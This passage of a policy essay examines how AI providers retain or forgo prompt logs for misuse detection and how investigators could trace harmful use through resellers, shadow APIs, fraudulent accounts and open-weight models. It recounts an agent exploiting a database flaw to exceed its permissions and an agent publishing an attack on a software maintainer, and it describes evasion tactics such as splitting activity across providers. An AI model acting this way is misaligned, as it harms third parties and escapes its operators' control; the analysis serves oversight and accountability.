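- Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's personal data, so the customer would have to amend contracts and revisit its legal basis for each use.
- European companies worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic, because it is a US company.
- US healthcare organisations need a special contract with any company that handles patient data for them. Many had one with AWS, but not necessarily with Anthropic.
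- AWS gave security teams no advance notice. It also logged changes to the new setting in a different place from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might not notice that someone had switched it on.

AWS withdrew the models after three days, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. They are now available again, but AWS itself keeps and reviews the content, even for customers who still have the old sharing setting. On Google's platform, authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts to Fable and Mythos models and ask the customer about them. Google Cloud may suspend a customer who doesn't deal with the problem.

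Leaving the content with the cloud company met Farris's main objection, but it didn't help customers who couldn't let any outsider keep or read their content. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. That is less intrusive, but an investigator would get the flagged messages without the harmless-looking ones around them.

In mid-August Anthropic was still defending its retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, but called retention essential for detecting and preventing attacks that span multiple requests. About a week later, OpenAI made clear that it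 wouldn't adopt one.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the system should catch. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for a cyberattack.

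Suppose an employee of a bank has those two conversations. OpenAI's existing filters check each request on its own as it arrives and find nothing wrong. The bank keeps the prompts and responses in storage it controls, where software reads the two conversations together and raises an alert. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversations. The bank investigates with its own records, and can send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal, to explain that the employee was testing the bank's defences, or to help investigate confirmed abuse.

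OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

In both versions, software has to read a decrypted copy of the text, so the privacy promise depends on what else can reach that copy. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Incidents are difficult because engineers usually repair a faulty system by looking at the data that made it fail.

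OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention either technology or explain how far back the software looks, how it identifies related conversations or how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper and start the rollout in September. No white paper seems to have appeared by early December, and it is unclear how far the rollout has gone. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that, without the paper, outsiders can't check whether the system finds patterns while nobody at OpenAI reads the content.

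### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes consultations with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Many accepted the security argument for retention but found it hard to let one more company hold their data.

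Under this system, a customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Filters still screen each request as it arrives. Software then checks a rolling window of stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any alert to the customer, whose staff handle it.

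Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that customers receive each alert as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses and which they can feed into their usual security software. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can review the content. On Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its environment. Microsoft's version is still to come.

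Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A company could presumably use its own keys and still leave the content with Anthropic, so an investigator who knows only that a company has joined the programme can't tell where its records are.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is. Press reports also differ on how long the customer must keep the content. it-daily's *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* reports that the 30-day requirement remains and only the location changes, while The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Which report is right may determine whether the content still exists when an investigator arrives after two months.

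It is also unclear what Anthropic learns from an alert. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, but Anthropic's announcement mentions only alerts that go directly to the customer.

Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for internal business applications. AWS says the arrangement on Bedrock lasts until December 31, 2026. So for now, some of Anthropic's largest customers can use its most capable models without the stored data that Anthropic called essential in August. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, but it has accepted, for several months, a risk it had described as serious.

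### The argument for keeping content with the provider

Anthropic's original case can be set out as three premises and a conclusion. The table shows where the two companies stand on each.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Some misuse shows only across many requests, sessions or accounts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nobody can look for patterns in data they have discarded | Accepts | Accepts |
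| A person has to read the content to confirm misuse | Its own reviewers in June; since September, the customer's staff can do it | Leaves the reading to the customer, and may act on the signal alone |
| So the provider has to keep the content | Held this in June; gave it up for eligible customers in September | Rejects |

The first premise has good support. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's September report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

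Records of a user's earlier questions can help identify an attacker. Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to justify any action. If each question is independent evidence of the same strength, ten such questions multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance rises to about 37%. Software that keeps no record of earlier questions can't combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 3 in 100,000.

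The second premise is true, but it doesn't establish what the provider should store. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). In the calculation above, the system needs to retain only a count of suspicious questions. But somebody has to decide in advance what to count. If a developer learns of a new attack method in November, it can search October's text for earlier examples if it kept that text, but October's counts won't include them.

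The premise also doesn't justify a period of 30 days in particular. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues only for "a meaningful period of time". A patient attacker could ask one question every five days, so a 30-day window would never hold more than about six. On the same assumptions, six questions raise the chance to less than 1%.

The calculation also supports the third premise. Even at 37%, most of the people flagged would be innocent, and the true figure would probably be lower because the questions aren't independent. For example, a security consultant might ask all ten in an afternoon. Someone who reads the conversations can often tell the consultant from the attacker. If OpenAI acts on a category and a severity alone, it may cut off the consultant, who can then appeal only by handing over the text.

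Anthropic still maintains that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Its customers mostly accepted that but wanted their own employees to do the reviewing, since they already have clearance to read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

Even if all three premises are true, the provider doesn't have to keep the content. Somebody has to store it, software has to search it and a person has to check the results, but an honest and attentive customer can do the storing and checking. Anthropic could therefore give up custody without abandoning its premises. Gogia told CBINEWS in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Since September, Anthropic has offered eligible customers an arrangement close to the one OpenAI wanted.

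Only the provider can compare activity across customers. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five companies, each company's storage contains only part of the pattern. Both announcements mention misuse spread across accounts, but neither explains whether the software can combine evidence from different customers' storage. If it can't, storing the records with customers defeats part of Anthropic's original purpose for retaining them.

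### Stolen credentials

Suppose a thief copies an API key from an accounting firm and uses the firm's account to prepare break-ins at other companies. Each request may look ordinary, but the change over time is a clue, as summaries of tax documents give way to questions about firewalls.

If the provider keeps the content, its software can detect the change and its reviewers can read what the thief asked for, but they can't be sure the firm isn't responsible until they ask it. AWS sends such questions to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so an address nobody reads can delay the inquiry or interrupt the firm's work.

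If the firm keeps the content, the alert goes to people who know whether anyone at the firm has a reason to ask about firewalls. The thief's prompts are in the firm's storage, and the firm has good reason to preserve them. An investigator might learn more from the firm than from the provider's copy, because the firm can also find out how the key was stolen.

That depends on somebody at the firm reading the alert. Help Net Security observes that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. A large bank has a security team on duty at night, but an accounting firm may not. The storage is also only as safe as the rest of the firm's cloud account, so a thief who stole an administrator's password along with the API key could delete the evidence.

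The metadata may show that the key was used from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning, which is reason enough to cancel it. But if nobody keeps the content, the firm would never learn what the thief had asked for or which companies to warn.

### A misbehaving agent in an honest customer's account

Now suppose the firm's own agent causes the harm. An employee asks it to reconcile two sets of accounts, but it doesn't have permission to open one of them, so it exploits a flaw in the database software to get in. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's system can help identify when an agent goes beyond what its user intended, as it does here.

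If the firm keeps the content, it can compare the transcript with the database server's own log, which the developer would never have had. That would probably be enough to establish what happened, but explaining why it happened is harder. The two announcements describe storing prompts and responses or, more loosely, "activity data", and neither mentions reasoning traces. Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. If the firm stores only the summary, investigators will lack the full reasoning trace, one of the few records that, in Ezell and colleagues' framework, can help identify every kind of cause.

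The developer is better placed to find out whether the same fault affects other customers. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents like those it had already found because it held the transcripts. If hundreds of customers each store their own records, OpenAI might see a rise in one category of alert and ask the affected customers for examples, but even an honest firm might refuse because the transcript contains its clients' finances or because its lawyers fear a claim.

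If the provider stores the transcripts, it will probably have deleted those of an unflagged malfunction long before the firm's annual audit. A firm that controls its own storage could keep its agents' transcripts until the audit was over.

If nobody has kept the content, the firm can see from the server log that its agent opened the database, but not what led up to it. Zero data retention doesn't stop the firm from recording its agents' work, so the firm can largely close this gap itself.

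### A customer who is the wrongdoer

Suppose instead that the accounting firm is a front, and its owners use the model to break into other companies.

Provider storage is most valuable here because the owners can't delete the provider's copy, and the police can obtain that copy with a warrant, without warning the owners. The provider's reviewers can also read flagged conversations, which Anthropic can keep for longer than 30 days. The owners might avoid all this by switching to a downloaded model, but they would lose the capabilities that made the hosted one attractive.

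If the customer stores the records and its owners are the culprits, the alert goes to them and reveals that someone has noticed. OpenAI would also learn the category and severity of the activity and could close the account. But unless the owners supplied the text, OpenAI would have none to check the alert against or to show a court what they had done. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's system would send even such a signal, though its filters would still block some individual requests.

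The owners could delete the stored files or make them unreadable. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK*, a guide to encrypting data with a customer's own key, warns that Anthropic can't recover the data if the customer deletes or disables the key. The feature is meant to protect customers from Anthropic and from anyone who breaks into its systems, but a dishonest customer can use it just as effectively to keep records from an investigator. The investigator would then be hardly better off than if nobody had kept the content.

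Both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible customers, which makes a front company less likely to get one. The large banks that helped design Anthropic's system are unlikely to be running criminal hacking operations, but one of their employees could be. The bank would then want to know about the employee, but it might also prefer that nobody else found out.

### What an investigator would have to obtain

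If a provider detects suspicious activity but doesn't hold the content, it can at best give an investigator the account holder's name, the times of the requests, and the category and severity of an alert. This tells the investigator whom to ask, but finding out what happened requires the customer's cooperation or a court order that arrives before the customer deletes anything. According to CBINEWS, Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer and doesn't remove it. He adds that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record, and that OpenAI never claimed it was.

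A victim outside the arrangement is in a weaker position. Suppose a company like Hugging Face finds an intruder's agents on its servers and asks Anthropic whether a Claude model was involved. Anthropic can search for the victim's server names if it holds the past month's content. If customers hold the content instead, the software that looks for misuse could in principle search their storage for those names and report any match. Neither company has described such a service, and customers who joined to keep outsiders away from their data might well object.

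Contracts could make the customer's copy more dependable by requiring storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period and having the provider keep hashes of the transcripts to detect changes. But a customer who controls the only key could still make every file unreadable. To prevent that, someone else would need a second key, perhaps an independent custodian who could use it only under a court order. A bank with nothing to hide might accept this, since its records would stay in its own account and the provider still couldn't read them.

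## Tracing use through resellers and embedded software

Records kept by a customer help an investigator only if the investigator knows who that customer is. When people use a model through a cloud platform, a reseller or another company's software, the developer's customer may be only the first of several companies between the developer and the person who typed a harmful request.

Two kinds of record connect the parties. Investigators need identity records to find the person responsible. These show who held a particular account or key, and when. The dates matter because keys can change hands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations while the account was in a victim's name. Investigators also need custody records, which show who supplied which model to whom, to find the model.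 For the online shop, a custody record might state that a help-desk vendor supplied a certain version of the developer's model through a certain cloud platform from March to June.

### One request, five parties

In an invented case, a tenant receives an email that appears to come from the letting agent, with new bank details for the rent, and pays $1,800 to a thief. The thief wrote and sent the email with a letter-writing app. The app passed the thief's request to an aggregator, a service that gives software makers access to many models through one account. The aggregator forwarded the request to a cloud platform, which ran the developer's model.

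Each company replaced the credential it received with its own. The thief logged in to the app with a password, the app used its key to send the request to the aggregator, and the aggregator used another key to send it to the cloud platform. The request therefore appeared to the cloud platform to come from the aggregator.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually keeps | What a lawful demand could obtain |
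|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which versions the platform offers, and total use | Its contract with the platform, release dates | The platform's name and the versions in service that day |
| Cloud platform | The full prompt, under the aggregator's account | Account, billing and usage records; for some models, prompts for up to 30 days | The aggregator's name, and the prompt if it still exists |
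| Aggregator | The full prompt, the app's key, the supplier it chose | Billing metadata; prompts often only if the customer agrees | The app's name, the time, the model and the supplier |
| App | The thief's account, internet address and wording, and the email | Account details, and chats until the user deletes them | The thief's contact and payment details, and the chat |
| End user | Everything the thief typed and received | Whatever is on the thief's devices | The devices themselves, under a search warrant |

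In the United States, investigators can generally get a subscriber's name and payment details with a subpoena, but need a warrant for the content of stored messages. Four of the five parties can each name the next party down.

If the cloud platform's filter flags the prompt, the investigator has to work through the aggregator to reach the thief. If the aggregator's records have been lost, perhaps because it went out of business, the platform still has the full prompt and the app still has the full chat. Their matching wording would prove the connection, but the investigator doesn't know which of the aggregator's customers to ask. If the aggregator had 5,000 customers, a court would be unlikely to approve a search of them all.

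The tenant's complaint would lead to the thief more quickly, because the email's technical headers name the app's mail server. But the app's records might show only that it had requested the cheapest model available from the aggregator. Anyone investigating why the model had complied with a request to impersonate a letting agent would then need the aggregator's records to identify the model.

The missing record could be very small. For each request, the aggregator needs one line that links the incoming request and its key to the outgoing request, the supplier and the model version. At 100 bytes a line and 20 million requests a day, the record would grow by 2 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes over two years. The lines contain none of what people wrote, so keeping them is much less intrusive than keeping prompts.

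Tracing a request through a long chain of companies also takes time. Suppose the investigator sends the first demand on the day of the request, and each company takes two weeks to answer. The investigator learns the aggregator's name on day 14, the app's on day 28 and the thief's on day 42. If the app deletes chats after 30 days, the investigator has only two days to get this one preserved after learning the app's name. A demand to a company in another country can take months. A 30-day retention period that is long enough for the first company in a chain might therefore be too short for the last.

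### Access that the developer never sold

Those companies all had contracts with each other, but other sellers obtain access by fraud and conceal its source. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their developers do not offer in China. The tenants advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

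Resellers pool API keys from many sources. Willison (2026), discussing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, stolen credit cards and other companies' unprotected support bots. If the online shop's customer-service agent were one of those bots, strangers' requests would reach the developer under the shop's name. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a trade with several layers, including merchants who register accounts in bulk and services that supply foreign phone numbers, in which most participants never deal with each other directly. So even a cooperative reseller might not know who opened the accounts it uses.

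Much of the evidence on the scale of this trade comes from developers' efforts to stop distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

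Although the accounts were fraudulent, Anthropic worked out who was behind them by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata from others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But these campaigns were large and repetitive, with variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, a pattern that the thief's single request for a letting agent's email would not leave.

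By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so investigators couldn't assume that all requests from one account came from the same organisation.

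Anthropic competes with these companies and has published its conclusions without most of the underlying records. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe the resale network similarly, though they may have relied partly on the developers' evidence. They write that the proxies make use harder to trace and that some aggregators automatically obscure information about users. They advise developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records, since a campaign spread across all three may look ordinary to each.

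On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers could combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If an attacker ran an open model on a private machine, no developer has a log for investigators to check, but if the attacker bought access from a reseller, the developer may have one under a false name.

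A reseller may have a fuller log than the developer. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save users' conversations without their knowledge and sell them to AI companies as training data. SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A reseller could therefore be selling records that a foreign investigator cannot obtain.

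### Getting a different model from the one named

A reseller can also lie about what it is selling. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places, such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

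Researchers requested eight models from each of three popular services and tested the 24 resulting combinations, or endpoints, between September and December 2025. A fingerprinting program called LLMmap sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. At another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the endpoint's answers differed substantially from that model's.

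Two of the services offered GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model for part of that period, but their answers most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One of the two charged the full official price. In contrast, two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to supply its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To test the accuracy of fingerprinting, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a different one. LLMmap reported a substitution where there was none 3% of the time and missed a real one 5% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints with no substitutions would produce about one false alarm, so errors are unlikely to explain all eleven failures. But the three services weren't a random sample, and a match with GLM-4-9B is strong evidence of a substitution but not proof.

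A service can supply the right model and still return worse answers than the developer's own API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on questions from US medical licensing exams was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. An investigator who reran the prompt behind a harmful answer through Google's API would probably get a better answer, and might wrongly conclude that the user had made up the complaint.

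Openly documented suppliers can also serve models that differ from the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some hosts compress a model to run it more cheaply, which could cause such a difference without any intent to deceive.

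In 2026 the substitution spread to developers' own services. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code. If one of those answers had caused harm, the victim would naturally have complained to Moonshot or DeepSeek. An outsider could have spent weeks trying to reproduce an answer with the published Kimi weights when it had come from Claude.

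In the same episode, the content of requests revealed a lot about users even though all the account names were false. Anthropic read enough of the forwarded requests to recognise an engineer working for a Chinese state-owned company and an IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency. Both thought they were using a Chinese model and had no reason to expect that a US company would read their work, let alone publish a description of it.

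### Products that do not name their base model

A company can also deliver the model it advertises without revealing what it was built from. In March 2026 Cursor, which made a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on another company's model. A user inspecting the software's traffic soon found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

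Lee Robinson of Cursor said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi with permission, through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

So the custody record existed, but only the companies involved had it. A court can demand their contracts, but that doesn't help a customer who reads that Kimi K2.5 tends to obey instructions hidden in files and needs to know whether Composer 2 might do the same. Cursor's training could have removed the fault or left it in place, and the customer wouldn't think to ask without knowing that the two models are related.

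Cursor's users learned from a leftover label that its model was built from another one. A different company could rename such a label, and outsiders would then need technical tests to tell whether the model was derived from an existing one. Those tests are harder when the owner offers the model only through an app.

### Identity checks on customers

The most direct remedy is to make customers prove who they are. A bank has to do this before opening an account, and a developer could ask for a passport or company registration before issuing an API key. Anthropic can require such proof when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it.

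Fraudsters already know how to get around identity checks. Lawfare reports that intermediaries in China generate fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds that parts of the trade exploit people who provide biometric data. An investigator who traced an account through a passport might therefore find someone who had sold a face scan for a few dollars. Checks still make fraud more expensive, since a reseller with 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 convincing identities.

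Identity checks also put honest customers at risk, because whoever checks their documents may keep copies. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Checking customers only on suspicion, as Anthropic does, puts fewer documents at risk, but the name on an account that never looks suspicious goes unverified.

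Even a perfect check identifies only the direct customer. In the tenant's case, the cloud platform could have inspected the aggregator's registration papers without learning anything about the thief. The app would have to check its own users, and few people would be willing to show a passport for help writing a letter. It seems more reasonable to verify the businesses in the chain thoroughly and let the app rely on ordinary account and payment details.

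Buyers can also check sellers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, and only one of the 17 had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the paper was finished. A buyer who uses an unregistered seller may have nobody to ask later, although a missing registration does not prove fraud.

### Passing a user code along the chain

An app can send a code for the end user with each request. OpenAI's API has a field for this, called a safety identifier, and Anthropic's has a similar one. If the app had labelled the thief's requests "user 7f3a" and the aggregator had passed the label on, the cloud platform could have seen that the same person had asked for twelve letters, each in the name of a different letting agent. The platform could then have had that user blocked without cutting off the whole app. Only the app can match the code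 to the thief's name.

The code that identifies a user has to be hard to trace back to that person. OpenAI recommends hashing a username or email address, but someone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. A random code that the app stores with the account is safer. Each app should also use different codes, or a company that serves many apps could follow one person from a dating app to a legal advice app.

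This method depends on every intermediary being honest. A reseller that wants to hide its customers can give them all the same code, or invent a new one for each request. A user can also defeat the method by opening another account with the app. It would work best in ordinary chains, where the companies have nothing to hide.

### Inventories of models

Software companies often keep a list of a product's components, known as a software bill of materials, to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. The same list could name the base model, its version, any further training and the company that hosts it. With such a list, a regulator or customer could have seen that Composer 2 contained Kimi K2.5. Some laws already require suppliers to pass on part of this information.

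An inventory contains no information about end users, so it poses little privacy risk. But it exposes business relationships, and publishing it would help attackers find every product that uses a vulnerable model. Companies could keep the full list confidential and give it to customers or investigators who need it.

A fixed list may also be too crude, because an aggregator can send one request to one supplier and the next to another. The product therefore needs a custody entry for each request as well as a list. The list also records only what the company believes it bought, so a firm that paid one of the shadow APIs for GPT-5 would have entered GPT-5 in good faith even if it received a different model.

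Buyers have to test a service to detect whether a reseller has substituted another model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers record the endpoint's address, the claimed model version and the date of access, and keep the raw responses. They also recommend repeating some fingerprint questions daily or every few thousand requests, because a service may change its supplier after passing a test. A business could do the same, but a reseller that recognised the test questions might send only those to the genuine model.

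### An agent without a known operator

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had offered a small change to Matplotlib's code, and Willison (2026) found signs that the account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

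The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors".

The post, the account name and the code were public, but outsiders could not tell who had set up the agent or whether a person had ordered the attack. 404 Media warned against assuming that the agent had acted alone, since people on the social network Moltbook had recently passed off their own writing as the work of agents.

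The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations Shambaugh never said. Shambaugh asked for a correction in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. He could get that error corrected because the article had a publisher he could identify and contact, but he could complain about the agent's post only to the agent itself.

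The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and had run it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that "no one company had the full picture". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

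Useful records probably existed. GitHub hosted the account and the blog, so it would normally have had the email address used to sign up and the IP addresses used to log in. Each model provider would have had account details and a record of part of the activity, and the operator's machine was the most likely place for a complete log. Shambaugh had no power to demand these records himself, but he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub identify the account's owner. US courts usually require some evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker, and calling someone prejudiced may well count as opinion rather than defamation. The same rule protects whistleblowers, so weakening it for cases like this one would put them at risk.

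The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose for agents could have helped without making the operator's name public. If the agent had been required to attach an identifier to its request on GitHub, and the organisation that issued it knew who the operator was, Shambaugh could have reported the identifier. The issuer could have passed on his complaint and suspended the identifier if nobody answered, and it would have disclosed the name only to a court. The issuer would still learn much about what people do with their agents, and a permanent identifier would let websites combine their records of an agent's activity. Issuing a different identifier for each website would reduce that risk.

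Nobody could have forced this operator to use an identifier, because OpenClaw ran on a machine the operator controlled. An agent can leave out its identifier, copy another agent's if no cryptographic signature prevents it, or log in as if it were a person. GitHub could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to recognise them as agents. Crabby-rathbun was easy to recognise. Its operator eventually came forward voluntarily and so might have accepted an identifier from the start, but the thief who wrote to the tenant would not have.

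## What remains traceable after an open-weight release

If the operator of crabby-rathbun had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on the agent's own machine, no model provider would have had even a partial record of what the agent did.

### Why a developer can't log local use

Downloaded weights do nothing until a separate program loads and runs them. The developer could publish a program that also reports every prompt, but users can run the weights with other software, delete the reporting code or disconnect the machine from the internet. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has an open model can just as easily disable the safety filters that some developers release with it. Training the model itself to report its use wouldn't work either, because a model only produces output, and no message is sent unless the operator's software sends it.

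The developer also can't tell how many copies exist, or take them back. OpenAI could withdraw its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because users reached the model through the company's service, but it can't take back downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

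The operator, on the other hand, can log everything. If the online shop runs its agent on downloaded weights, it can keep the full reasoning trace, which a commercial provider might show only in summary. It can also keep the exact model for as long as it likes. An honest shop may therefore be able to investigate its agent better with downloaded weights than with rented access. But an outside investigator would depend on the shop for nearly all the evidence.

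### The same weights on a host's machines

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a host that runs the weights on its own machines and sells access through an API. The host can keep prompts and outputs, link them to an account and close the account, much as a developer can with a closed model. The developer doesn't see these records unless it is also the host.

This difference mattered in a cyberattack on Ukraine in 2025. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian state service responsible for secure communications, describes malware called LAMEHUG. Attackers emailed it to government bodies while posing as a ministry representative. It collected system information and stole documents from infected computers, using commands that a language model wrote. Ukrainian specialists linked the attack,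 with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The malware queried the model through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

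Alibaba had published the weights but wasn't running the model used in the attack, so it would have had no log of what happened. Hugging Face was more likely to have one, because the infected computers sent their requests through its API. A log of those requests could have included each computer's internet address, and so could have served as a list of victims. The account names would have been less useful, since a stolen token identifies its rightful owner. Neither report mentions what Hugging Face logged.

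The attackers could have avoided using a host, but not easily. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is far too large to email. They could have run it on a server they controlled, but the infected computers would then have had to contact that server, and if the attackers had rented it, the company that owned it might have had a record of them.

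### Which records can exist

After an open-weight release, several parties may still hold useful records, though many of these cover copies of the model rather than how people used them.

| Record | Who may hold it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Archived releases and checksums | Developer, model-sharing platform | Which model and version a file contains |
| Download counts | Platform | Roughly how far a model has spread |
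| Download requests and accounts | Platform | Who may have obtained a copy, and when |
| Licence acceptances | Platform, developer | Who agreed to the terms, and whom to warn about a fault |
| Declared parent models | Platform, usually in public | Which other models may have the same fault |
| Host's activity log | Host | What happened, under which account, and perhaps why |
| Computer rental records | Cloud company | Who rented the machine, and when |
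| Files and logs on the machines involved | Operator, victim | What happened, and sometimes which model was involved and why |

### Checksums and altered copies

A checksum is a hash of a whole file. If the developer publishes the checksums of its weights, an investigator who finds a model on a seized computer can calculate the file's checksum and compare the two. A match identifies the release almost beyond doubt. The investigator can then do reruns with any copy that has the same checksum, even if the developer has deleted the original.

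A model's name is much weaker evidence. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could register an abandoned account name on Hugging Face and put a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would then get the attackers' version. If the shop had recorded only the name, its records could look correct even though it had been running the attackers' model.

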